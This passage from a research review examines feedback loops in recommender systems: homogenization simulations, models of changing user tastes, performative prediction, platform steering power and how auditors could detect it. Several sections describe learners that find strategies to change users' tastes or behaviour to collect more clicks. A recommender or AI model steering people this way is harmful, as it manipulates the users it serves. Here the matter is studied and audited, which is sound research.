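The description also left details open, such as whether a new item stays in users' lists after its first appearance. Lucherini and colleagues tried many versions and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. This confirms that the description can produce the result, but it is weaker evidence that the result still holds after small changes.

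Changing one line among hundreds of lines of code reversed part of this result. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, describe an early attempt in which the same team paired users by their true preferences. With these pairs, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenized users less than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender homogenized them far more than the random one.

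The choice of pairs probably explains the reversal. Pairing users who look alike in a recommender's model tends to raise the overlap under that recommender, because it gives them similar lists. Pairing users with similar true tastes raises the benchmark instead, because the ideal recommender gives those users similar lists. Random pairs favour neither recommender, so Chaney and colleagues' result for them is their best evidence that users became more alike than their tastes would explain.

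Lucherini and colleagues also extended the simulation to let item creators respond to demand. Creators started with a fairly even spread of subjects and shifted towards whatever users had just chosen from them. Over time each creator's range of subjects narrowed, even under random recommendations, and it narrowed most with popularity ranking and social filtering.

They infer that users became more alike as well, but their own measure, the distance between the average items that two users consumed, rose above the ideal level, which should mean that users had moved apart. The Jaccard index couldn't show which was true because it counts only identical items. If two people follow different creators whose work grows more alike, their index stays at 0.

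### Simulated shoppers and listeners

More recent simulations start from real records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two more years of purchases, retraining the recommender every month. They compared customers who always bought from a recommended list of 20 product categories with customers who never did.

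The outcome depended heavily on the recommender. The average similarity between pairs of customers, measured by the Jaccard index, rose by 110% under LightGCN, a model that learns from the network of customers and purchases. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. Similarity fell by as much as 33% under NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven systems. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, because one of the least accurate systems also made customers slightly less alike.

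For their 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues added listening records from the music site Last.fm and tested eight recommenders. On the Amazon data, three of them more than doubled the overlap between users when users went from ignoring recommendations to always following them. One of the three, SpectralCF, also raised the Gini coefficient of purchases from 0.71 to 0.95. On the Last.fm data, no recommender raised the overlap by more than about 15%. The 366 listeners had 9,254 artists to choose from, while the 1,021 Amazon customers had only 1,448 items, so the listeners' choices were less likely to coincide.

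The 2026 paper also reports that each person's consumption became less diverse over time, in both datasets and under every recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. However, they report the same decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Some of the decline must therefore come from the rule for users' independent choices. That rule takes 40% of the options from currently popular items and 40% from the user's own history, so it also creates a feedback loop.

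The measure is also narrower than the word "diversity" suggests. It is a Gini coefficient over the items a person has already consumed, so it measures how evenly she divides her attention among them. A listener who splits her time equally between two artists scores 0, and so does one who splits it equally among 200.

Both papers use monthly retraining in every condition, so neither isolates the effect of retraining. The 2025 paper lists retraining frequency as a question for future work.

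### Concentration without retraining

Some concentration would arise even if a platform never retrained. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) analyses a recommender that is designed only to serve its users but has only noisy data about their fixed tastes. When the evidence about a user is unclear, the recommender's best guess is that she belongs to the majority.

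For example, suppose 20% of users prefer folk and 80% prefer pop. The system receives a signal that averages 0 for folk fans and 1 for pop fans, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, and recommends folk when the signal is below a cut-off. If the groups were equal in size, the best cut-off would be 0.5. Because pop fans are four times as common, it is about 0.15. With that cut-off, the system recommends folk to only 16% of users, and 62% of folk fans get the music they prefer, compared with 95% of pop fans. If the standard deviation doubles to 1, the share of users who are recommended folk falls to 6%.

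Haupt proves that when the noise is symmetric between the groups, the minority's content never reaches more than the minority's share of users. When the noise is asymmetric, the minority's content can reach anywhere from no users to twice that share. Suppose 20% of users are folk fans and the rest are pop fans, and all the folk fans and a quarter of the pop fans send the same signal. A user who sends that signal is equally likely to be either, so the system could reasonably recommend folk to everyone who sends it, which is 40% of users, or twice the folk fans' share.

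Haupt's model has only one round, but confounding could make the problem worse if the process were repeated. If a platform mistook the share of users who received folk (16%) for the share who prefer it, it would set a stricter cut-off next time and recommend folk to even fewer people.

### Removing the recommender's influence from the data

One way to correct the log is to give more weight to choices of items that the user was unlikely to see. In the example of songs A and B, a listener had a 90% chance of seeing A and a 10% chance of seeing B. Dividing each song's plays by its chance of being seen gives 450/0.9 = 500 for A and 50/0.1 = 500 for B, which restores the tie.

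Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting methods and found that, with repeated training, they could both raise utility and reduce homogenization. They gave no figures and left a full study for later. Reweighting requires the platform to record which items it showed and the probability of showing each one. If a song had a 1% chance of appearing, each play counts as 100, so a few accidental plays can distort the result. Reweighting can't correct for songs that had no chance of appearing, because they have no plays to reweight.

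Confounding affects tests of recommenders as well as their training. New systems tend to score better on a platform's log if they resemble the system the platform was using when it collected the data. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site whose ratings many researchers use as test data. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which finds patterns across users' past choices, so other collaborative-filtering systems will probably do well on its data.

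Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover people's original ratings from a single table of ratings, with no record of what the site recommended. They assume that the system predicts missing ratings from similarities between items, that users adopt these predictions at a constant rate α, and that the adopted ratings feed into the next round of predictions. They then split the table into separate patterns of taste with singular value decomposition, a standard method for breaking a table into simpler parts. Under their assumptions, a pattern whose true strength is σ appears in the observed ratings with strength

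σ / (1 − ασ²)

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 appears as 0.67, and one of strength 0.9 appears as about 4.7. Feedback therefore exaggerates the strongest patterns most. Solving the formula for σ gives each pattern's original strength.

Sinha and colleagues compare the corrected ratings with the observed ones and flag those that seem to show a recommender's influence. They flagged 4% to 5% of the ratings in two datasets from Jester, a joke site that had no recommender at the time, and 27% of those from Netflix, which had one. The share rose from 28% to 38% across three successively larger MovieLens datasets. In a music experiment without an item-based recommender, they flagged 15% of ratings from people who could see how often others had downloaded each song and 11% from people who couldn't. The 11% suggests a fair number of false alarms, so the method seems better suited to comparing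 datasets than to counting how many ratings a recommender changed.

The correction also assumes that recommendations influence ratings less than people's true tastes do. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is most plausible over short periods, so the assumption may fail on a platform that has retrained on its own data for years. They didn't train a recommender on the corrected ratings, so their work doesn't show whether doing so would reduce homogenization.

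## The objection that the results follow from the assumed user

Sceptics argue that much of the research builds its conclusion into the simulated user. If every showing of an item raises the user's interest in it, the simulation will find that recommenders narrow interests. The system shows some items more than others, which raises interest in them and leads the system to show them even more. This result follows from the assumption about the user, without running the simulation. In the simplest case that Jiang and colleagues studied, an interest either grows without limit or fades away, depending only on whether the model assumes that each exposure strengthens or weakens it.

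In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should build user models from effects that psychologists have observed, and reject models whose predictions are implausible. They consider the unlimited interests in Jiang and colleagues' model implausible. They also object that Kalimeris and colleagues let the system's estimate of a user directly change her true tastes, which may misrepresent what causes tastes to change. They add that Carroll and colleagues borrowed a theory of chosen preferences from economics without discussing whether it applies to people using recommenders.

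One way to test the objection is to change the user model and see which conclusions survive.

### Four other rules

In the first three rows of the table, π is the user's taste, v is the item shown, and a, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change. Her rating of an item is the sum of the products of matching entries in π and v.

| Assumption | Change after one showing | If the system repeats one item |
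|---|---|---|
| Liking grows with exposure | a(v − π) | taste settles on the item |
| Liking depends on surprise | a·s(v − π) after a good surprise of size s, a·s(−v − π) after a bad one | taste rises, collapses and later rises again |
| Liking returns to a baseline π₀ | a(π₀ − π) | taste ends at the baseline |
| Liking fades through satiation | enjoyment drops, then recovers during a break | enjoyment falls towards a floor |

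People tend to like things more as they see them more often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each extra showing raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Much of the other research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, so it provides little evidence about songs or news.

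Under this rule, an interest that starts at 0.2 and moves a tenth of the way towards an item at 1 with each showing reaches 0.996 after 50 showings and never passes 1. Interests stay within limits, but they can still narrow. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, when a recommender always showed the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's taste settled on one item. When the recommender chose at random, with higher odds for items with higher predicted ratings, her taste kept moving among the items.

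Surprise works differently because the same rating can raise or lower interest. Suppose a user rates an item 0.8. If her recent average is 0.5, the item has exceeded her expectations and she moves towards it, but if her average is 1, it has disappointed her and she moves away. Curmei and colleagues measure surprise by the arctangent of the gap between the rating and the average. (Their printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would contradict their description.) With a = 0.1 and the item at 1, the good surprise raises her interest by about 0.006 and the bad one lowers it by about 0.036. The bad surprise is smaller but has a larger effect because it pulls her towards the item's opposite, which is far from her current position.

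This imbalance produces a cycle. A recommender that shows the top-rated item keeps raising her interest until her expectations catch up. A slightly disappointing showing then lowers her interest, which makes the next showing more disappointing, until she has almost no tastes left. Once her expectations fall far enough, some other item surprises her and the cycle begins again. Curmei and colleagues say they know of no such cycle in the psychological literature, so this rule may be wrong too.

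The rule with a baseline represents hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a change. On its own, the rule returns the user to π₀ whatever she sees, so no recommender could have a lasting effect on her. The rule is also a poor fit for some of the evidence for it. In one experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute of listening. The rule ignores what the user is hearing, so it can't explain why hearing a song would make her enjoy that song less.

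Curmei and colleagues prove that tastes stay bounded under any mixture of the exposure, surprise and baseline rules, whatever the system recommends. But this result follows from the assumptions, just as the unlimited interests did. Each rule moves taste part of the way towards the item, the item's opposite or the baseline, so taste can never leave the region that those points and its starting position enclose.

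### Satiation

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model the loss of enjoyment directly. A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Here each option is an item with its own satiation level S, which starts at 0. Leaving out random noise, the rules are

- enjoyment = b − λS
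- next S = ρ(S + 1) if the system showed the item, or ρS if it didn't

where b is the enjoyment of a fresh item, λ is how strongly satiation reduces it, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over.

With b = 3, λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, a song brings 3 units of enjoyment on the first play, 1.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third. If the system then skips it once, the next play brings about 1.7. If the system plays only that song, enjoyment falls towards 0. If it alternates between two such songs, enjoyment settles at 2 per play, and if it rotates through five, at about 2.9.

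Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same b, λ and ρ, the best policy is to rotate through them. They also prove that a greedy recommender, which always picks the item the user would enjoy most now, does this. A myopic learner would therefore give this user variety without being instructed to. This is the opposite of the result in the self-reinforcing models, where following the user's responses concentrates her on a few items.

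When items differ, planning ahead can increase the total value to the user. Suppose a user's favourite song is worth 1.75 when fresh and another song is worth 1, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Over three plays, a greedy recommender plays the favourite twice and gets 1.75 + 1.25, then 1 from either song, for a total of 4. Playing the favourite, the other song and the favourite again gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. The long-horizon policy gains by managing the user's state, as the first view predicts, but it does so by giving her a rest from her favourite song.

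To plan like this, the system needs an estimate of how quickly she tires of each item. Liu and colleagues' method gets this by first showing every item many times in a row, which takes about 100 of the first 1,000 steps. So even here the system may serve the user badly for a while to learn how she responds. The model also treats items as independent, although someone tired of pizza from one restaurant would probably not want it from another. Liu and colleagues describe satiation as one of several plausible patterns, including brand loyalty, in which enjoyment grows with repetition.

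### Self-reinforcement that a recommender can hold still

A self-reinforcing user does not have to drift. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, where tastes change direction but not strength, a user with taste p moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. After she sees item q, her new taste points in the direction of

p + η(p·q)q

where p·q is her rating and η sets the speed. Repetition works quickly. If η is 0.1, her rating of a repeated item rises from 0.1 to about 0.74 after 25 showings and above 0.99 after 50.

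Earlier work on this rule found that if everyone sees the same random content, the population splits between two opposite poles. Personalised recommendations can instead cause what the paper calls mode collapse. If each user keeps seeing the item closest to her taste, everyone near that item converges on it. With 20 items available, a thousand people with slightly different tastes would end up with at most 20 tastes, which need not be extreme or opposed.

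The paper also shows that the system can prevent the drift by mixing items around the user's starting taste. For example, if it alternates equally between two items that lie 20 degrees to either side of her taste, their pulls cancel on average, and she still rates both at about 0.94 out of 1. The proof assumes that the system knows her starting taste and that her sensitivity to recommendations declines over time. If her sensitivity stays constant, her taste keeps fluctuating. The user model alone therefore doesn't determine the result, since the same user can converge on one item or stay roughly where she began, depending on what the system recommends.

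### Users who resist or steer

The users in all these models respond automatically. Mollabagher gives one user a way to resist. Whenever this user's opinion is more than a set distance from where it started, she divides her probability of clicking on a recommendation by a fixed factor, such as 1.2. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion and her neighbours' opinions, and the average includes the recommendation only if she clicks on it.

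Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and 100 equally connected users all start at −1 and receive recommendations at 1. If 99 of them always click, they settle at about 0.11. If the remaining user clicks nine times in ten, she settles at about 0.02 on average. If she resists, her probability of clicking falls to 0 and she settles at about −0.78. She would return to −1 if her neighbours, who are still clicking, had no influence on her.

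Her complete withdrawal also depends on the assumptions, because her probability of clicking can fall but never rise. The proofs also assume that the platform never changes its recommendation. In a simulation where the platform tried something new every five steps and kept whatever got the most clicks, her clicking fell less often, because the platform sometimes found content closer to her opinion. One resister among 100 users barely affected the platform's click rate, so the platform had little reason to change because of her.

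Users can also act to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other users' feeds. The sample is small and came from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, so the share among all users could be different. Still, the finding casts doubt on simulations that treat every click as a sincere response to an item.

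In Fedorova and colleagues' model, users' tastes are fixed and the recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of ratings. Suppose, for example, that 900 readers rate a popular book 1, 100 others rate a niche book 1, and all other ratings are 0. The two patterns have strengths of √900 = 30 and √100 = 10. If the system discards patterns weaker than 14, it learns nothing about the niche readers. But if 450 of the popular book's readers also rate the niche book 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 14.9 and the system keeps it. The niche readers then get their book, and the 450 still get the popular one, which they rate higher.

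Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea by adding simulated activism to reading records from the book site Goodreads. This improved recommendations for niche readers and had very little effect on overall accuracy. A platform that values engagement also gains from the activism, because the inflated ratings count as engagement. This shows that a log can record what people want the system to do instead of what they like, though it doesn't show that users can protect their own tastes.

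### What a conditional reading saves

Defenders of the simulations can reply that the claims are conditional: if a system can influence its users in a certain way, a learner trained in a certain way will use that influence. This can be true even if real users respond differently from simulated ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, articles from the other side made users more partisan. If such articles made real people more moderate, the simulation would mispredict a recommender's effect on them, but it would still show that Q-learning can find a strategy that gives up clicks now to change a user and collect more clicks later.

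The reply works best for claims about learners. Krueger and colleagues' tests of outer loops need no user model, because their simplest environments contain no users. The general point about incentives also holds for several kinds of user. With satiation, planning ahead helps because it lets the user recover. For users affected by mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's taste has just been moving. This pushes the user through the range of content faster. It achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard method that is provably the best compromise between the two for users with fixed tastes. The researchers designed the strategy by hand, so the result shows that the incentive exists but not that a learner would find the strategy. It also shows that a recommender can exploit its influence without narrowing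 what people consume, so a measure of diversity could fail to detect the exploitation.

The reply is not enough to support claims about what will happen to real people. If the assumed influence has the wrong direction, the learner may have a reason to do something quite different. If the assumed influence is too large, the learner may have no reason to use it. In the example with strong left-wing users, showing opposing articles first lowered expected clicks when their polarising effect was weak. The conditional claim would still be true in that case, but it would not apply.

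The reply is even weaker when the conclusion is that the user changes. Jiang and colleagues' theorem on strong degeneracy assumes the outward push that produces extreme interests. The theorem is still correct as a conditional statement, but it gives no independent reason to expect extreme interests.

This objection applies less to Chaney and colleagues' finding that choices grow more alike, because their users' tastes never change. The finding still depends on how those users choose, including their strong preference for items near the top of a list. Users who tired of similar items or clicked strategically could produce a different result.

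Proposed remedies are especially sensitive to the user model. For example, random recommendations restrain some simulated users but push others to an extreme. A remedy that works for one simulated user therefore needs testing on others before anyone relies on it.

A platform could check the predictions of some of these user models. If mere exposure drives a user's tastes, her ratings should stay fairly steady even as the content changes. If surprise drives them, her ratings should swing up and down, with larger and faster swings when the recommender favours her top-rated items more strongly. Curmei and colleagues did not test either prediction on platform data.

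## Whether a learner must foresee its influence to gain from it

The first two views agree that a recommender can change its users, but they differ over whether its training has to reward it for doing so. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) makes this difference precise by studying forecasts that change what they forecast. It compares where a learner ends up if it ignores its influence with where it ends up if it takes that influence into account.

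The first of these end points is the performatively stable model. It is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns it unchanged. The second is the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

The stable model θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over θ, with the data held fixed. The optimal model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with θ.

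The idea of a stable point began as a reply to Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a graph that plots the outcome against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

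### A forecast that raises the chance of a click

Suppose a site forecasts the probability q that a user will click on an item, and gives the item a better position when q is higher. Her actual click probability is then 0.3 + 0.5q. The site's loss is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if she clicks and q² if she doesn't.

Suppose a site starts by forecasting a click probability of 0 for a user. She clicks 30% of the time, so the site retrains and forecasts 0.3. The higher forecast leads to a better position, which raises her click probability to 0.45, so the site retrains again.

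| Forecast | Click probability it causes | Expected loss on the previous data | Expected loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.210 | 0.270 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.249 | 0.248 |
| 0.6 (the limit) | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The forecast settles at 0.6, the stable point, where her click probability is also 0.6.

A learner that accounts for its influence treats the click probability p as 0.3 + 0.5q, where q is its forecast. Its expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², or p − 2pq + q², which becomes 0.3 − 0.1q after substituting for p. This is lowest at q = 1, so the learner forecasts a certain click, which raises her click probability to 0.8 and gives an expected loss of 0.20.

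As the second view predicts, retraining doubled the user's click probability even though nothing in the procedure favoured an increase. The learner that accounts for its influence moved her further because doing so improved its results, which is what the first view predicts.

Retraining also benefited from the change. A forecast of 0.6 would have had a loss of 0.30 on the original user, the same as the starting forecast of 0, so the whole fall from 0.30 to 0.24 comes from steering. But this was luck, because retraining from a different starting forecast can increase the loss. If the site starts with the optimal forecast of 1, retraining lowers the forecast to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and the loss in use rises from 0.20 towards 0.24. Each new forecast fits the latest clicks better but makes the next clicks harder to predict.

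The slope of the loss shows what retraining leaves out. A small increase in q changes the loss in use by two amounts per unit:

- q − 0.6, from fitting the clicks as they are now
- 0.5 − q, from changing the clicks

They add up to −0.1 at every forecast, so raising the forecast always lowers the loss. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the q − 0.6 term, which is zero at the stable point, so it stops there.

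### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how strongly the model influences the data. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the data they produce may differ by at most εd, measured as the average distance the data points would have to move to turn one set into the other. The loss must curve upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, so each set of data has a single best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

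In the click example, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so the distance should at least halve each time. It halves exactly, from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15.

Stronger influence can prevent convergence. Suppose a road is congested with probability 1 − q when the forecast of congestion is q, because drivers avoid it after a high forecast. Then ε is 1, which narrowly fails the condition, and retraining from a forecast of 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. A forecast of 0.5 is stable, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

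If the response to a forecast has a jump, there may be no stable forecast. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 after any forecast of at least one half and 1 after any lower forecast. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no forecast matches the outcome it causes.

Foresight can also make little difference when the influence is weak. The distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the click example, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. If the influence were a hundredth as strong, the two forecasts could differ by at most 0.005, and the first two views would predict almost the same behaviour.

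### Stable users are not always predictable users

Retraining can make people harder to predict. Suppose the click probability is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the model's forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have a loss of 0.1. Retraining from 0 gives forecasts of 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and they settle at 0.5, where the user's clicks are as unpredictable as a coin toss. The loss there is 0.25, the highest of any forecast in use. Yet at every step, the retrained model is the best fit to the data it was trained on.

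Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warned that stable models can be far from optimal and developed methods that directly reduce a model's loss in use. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report that Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic's work and a 2025 paper by Perdomo also include examples in which the stable model has the highest possible loss.

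A learner that accounts for its influence doesn't always push for more clicks either. If the starting click probability in the main example is lowered from 0.3 to 0.2, the loss in use becomes 0.2 + 0.1q. The optimal forecast is then 0, which keeps the user's click probability at 0.2, while retraining raises it to 0.4. A learner that maximised clicks would still forecast 1. Russell's claim that systems change people to make them predictable therefore doesn't settle the direction of the change, which depends on where the user starts, how she responds and what the learner is scored on.

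### How much a platform can steer

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner measure how far a platform could move people if it tried. For each change f that the platform could make to its system, they compare a person's data now, z(u), with the data she would generate after the change, z_f(u). Performative power is the average difference under the most influential change:

P = max over f of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

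An investigator chooses which changes to consider, which people to include and how to measure the difference. In the click example, suppose the data are the click probability and the site can choose any forecast. Starting from the stable point at 0.6, the site has the most influence if it forecasts 0, which lowers the click probability from 0.6 to 0.3, so P is 0.3. If half the users ignored the item's position, P would fall to 0.15.

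This measures an ability, whether or not the platform uses it. The investigator doesn't have to know what the platform is trying to achieve. The effect of any one change the platform could make is a minimum for P, since the most influential change must have at least as large an effect.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner use this to get a figure from existing research on search advertising. A 2015 study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam estimated that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average of 0.0233. A search company could swap the top two advertisements for everyone, so its power is at least 0.0048, provided that one person's results don't affect what others click on. The figure measures what people click on when they see the page and is not evidence that their tastes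 change. Hardt and his colleagues also treat power and harm as separate questions.

The paper also separates gains from learning and from steering by the evidence each requires. To learn, a firm can train on historical data. To steer deliberately, it needs to know how people would respond to a model it hasn't released, which it can find out from randomised experiments or by modelling their responses. The extra gain from steering is at most 4LP, so a firm with almost no power can do little better than fit its data. With more power, this limit becomes uninformative. In the click example it is at least 1.2, although squared error can't exceed 1 and the actual gain from steering is only 0.04.

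Competition reduces the gain from steering because each firm controls less of what people see. This weakens the incentive that the first view describes, but the feedback loop remains. If the firms share users equally, the paper shows that their models approach a stable point as the number of firms grows. If they colluded, they would choose an optimal point together. Suppose the user in the click example responds to the average forecast of several sites, each of which accounts for its own influence. One site would forecast 1, two would each forecast 0.7, and ten would each forecast about 0.61. Even with a thousand sites, her click probability would stay near 0.6, twice what it would be if they all forecast 0.

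### Stability without assumptions about people

Most guarantees for retraining require people to respond weakly and smoothly to the model, and no platform can assume they will. Farina and Perdomo remove this requirement by letting a learner choose at random among the models it has used. A stable mixture of models is much easier to find than a single stable model, which may not exist. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that even when a single stable model does exist, finding it can be a problem with no known efficient solution.

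Farina and Perdomo prove that if a learner's average regret per round is close to zero, an equal mixture of all the models it has used is close to stable, however people respond to them. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Many standard methods, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes, keep the average regret this low over time.

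The proof has two steps. First, low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the data the learner received. Second, each data point is a fair draw from the responses to the model in use at the time, so differences between the sampled and expected losses average out to zero. For the click example, the paper's bound for gradient descent is (1 + ln T)/T after T clicks or non-clicks. After 1,000 rounds, no fixed forecast would beat the mixture by more than about 0.008 per round on the mixture's own data.

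Randomising also works despite the jump that made ordinary retraining fail. If the learner retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest, its forecasts approach one half. Each forecast still causes an outcome of 0 or 1, but over many rounds no fixed forecast would fit those outcomes better.

Regret leaves out the gain from steering because it compares forecasts on fixed data. Suppose the site forecasts 0.6 and the user clicks 60% of the time. On the same data, a forecast of 1 would have a loss of 0.4, so the site's regret relative to that forecast is zero. But if the site had actually forecast 1, the user's clicks would have changed and the loss would have been only 0.20.

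Farina and Perdomo extend the result to people who respond to the whole history of models, as music listeners might. They argue that this helps explain why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. This holds for the model's fit, since the learner has no reason to keep replacing its model with another fixed one, but the user's interests can still escalate. If an interest grows until she clicks 99% of the time, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a learner can have low regret by raising its forecast along with her interest. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the results on degeneracy.

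### Which procedures reach which point

What decides the outcome is whether a candidate model's score includes the change in people that the model causes.

| Procedure | Data used to score a candidate | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the latest data | responses to the previous model | a stable point if influence is weak, otherwise possibly a cycle |
| Gradient descent or retraining on all past data | responses to the models used so far | a stable mixture, if regret is low |
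| Small live changes, keeping those that work | responses to the candidate itself | a point that no small change improves |
| Wide exploration with live users | responses to the candidate itself | close to an optimal point |
| Modelling how people respond | predicted responses to the candidate | an optimal point, if the model is right |

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that firms usually want the optimal point, but researchers often aim for a stable one because it needs only retraining and is easier to verify. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts algorithms in a similar way and warns that retraining may settle at a point that is inaccurate and unfair.

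A learner can reach the optimal point without foreseeing its influence. If the site in the click example tries forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 on two random groups, the losses are 0.24 and 0.23. The site can keep 0.7 and repeat the test with 0.8 without knowing why the higher forecast works. An outer loop that selects among learners works the same way if it scores them after their users have responded. If the benefit comes later, as with the item that gets fewer clicks at first, the test must run long enough to include it.

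A learner can also explore without trying every forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses the responses to one model to estimate the loss of others, then allows a margin for how much switching models could change those responses. Suppose the site forecasts 0.6 and knows that changing the forecast by d changes the click probability by at most 0.5d. On the current clicks, a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.6, and the margin is 0.3. Its loss in use would therefore be at least 0.3, which is more than the current forecast's loss, so the site can rule it out. A forecast of 1 has a loss of 0.4 and a margin of 0.2. Its loss in use could be as low as 0.2, so it is worth trying.

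### What an auditor could observe

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple check for stability. The auditor collects data while the model is in use, trains the best model on those data and compares it with the one in use. At the stable point in the click example, retraining gives the same forecast, 0.6. A site at the optimal point forecasts 1 while users click 80% of the time. On the data collected there, a forecast of 0.8 would lower the loss from 0.20 to 0.16, but using that forecast would raise the loss to 0.22, so the site has a reason not to adopt it. A company that repeatedly turns down models that fit its data better may therefore be taking its influence into account. Its model may also be outdated, or it may have a goal other than accuracy, so the auditor would need to rule these out.

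Passing the check does not rule out steering. If the site can choose the item's position separately from its forecast, it can give the item the best position, raise the click probability to 0.8 and forecast 0.8, which has a loss of 0.16. Its forecasts are then perfectly calibrated, meaning they match how often people click, and retraining would leave them unchanged, as with the user who came to pick sport nine days in ten. An auditor looking for steering therefore has to examine how the company chooses what to display as well as how it forecasts.

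To measure the influence, an auditor needs the forecasts to vary. If similar users all receive a forecast of 0.6 and click 60% of the time, the log is consistent with a strong influence or none. Giving a random group a forecast of 0.5 would distinguish these possibilities. If their click rate falls to 55% and the response is a straight line, the slope is 0.5, and the auditor can calculate both the stable and the optimal forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the platform must record its predictions alongside users' features and responses. Without randomisation, an auditor can still separate the effect of a prediction from that of the features behind it in some cases, such as when the predictions take only a few distinct values, but this isn't guaranteed when the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of the features.

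Current users may also be a poor guide to potential users. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish an app's existing users from all its potential users and allow predictions to affect both groups. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it, so when a platform steers behavior strongly, both the platform and an auditor may have less reliable evidence about people it hasn't reached.

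The company's records would help show which point its training is approaching. If it chooses models by their error on logged data, its training is probably heading for a stable point, even if its users change a great deal along the way. If it chooses them by live results, its selection can reward steering. An auditor could compare both sets of results for the models the company released and those it rejected. Where a released model did worse than the rejected ones on logged data but better with live users, the auditor could check whether it had changed the users.

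## Whether hiding or removing the incentive protects users

A company could try to keep a recommender from learning to steer users by hiding or removing the incentive during training, rather than checking for steering afterward. Some methods leave the incentive in place but try to hide it from the learner, either by having it optimize only immediate rewards or by training it only on past logs. Other proposals change the score itself, either by excluding effects that come through changes in the user's tastes or by judging recommendations according to a chosen set of tastes.

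### Short horizons

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe three effects of shortening a learner's horizon. It rules out influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows. It also removes the incentive for some other influence, because the clicks lost at first aren't recovered within the horizon. In the earlier example, item B gets 0.4 clicks the first time and 0.8 from then on, while item A always gets 0.6. But a shorter horizon also leaves out the later losses that influence causes. A user who falls for clickbait trusts the next recommendation less, and a learner that counts only the next click doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

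Long horizons have the opposite weakness, because they can make it optimal to change a user's tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a user has two possible sets of tastes and can't go back after changing. If the change raises the average reward per step at all, every optimal policy changes her tastes once the horizon is long enough.

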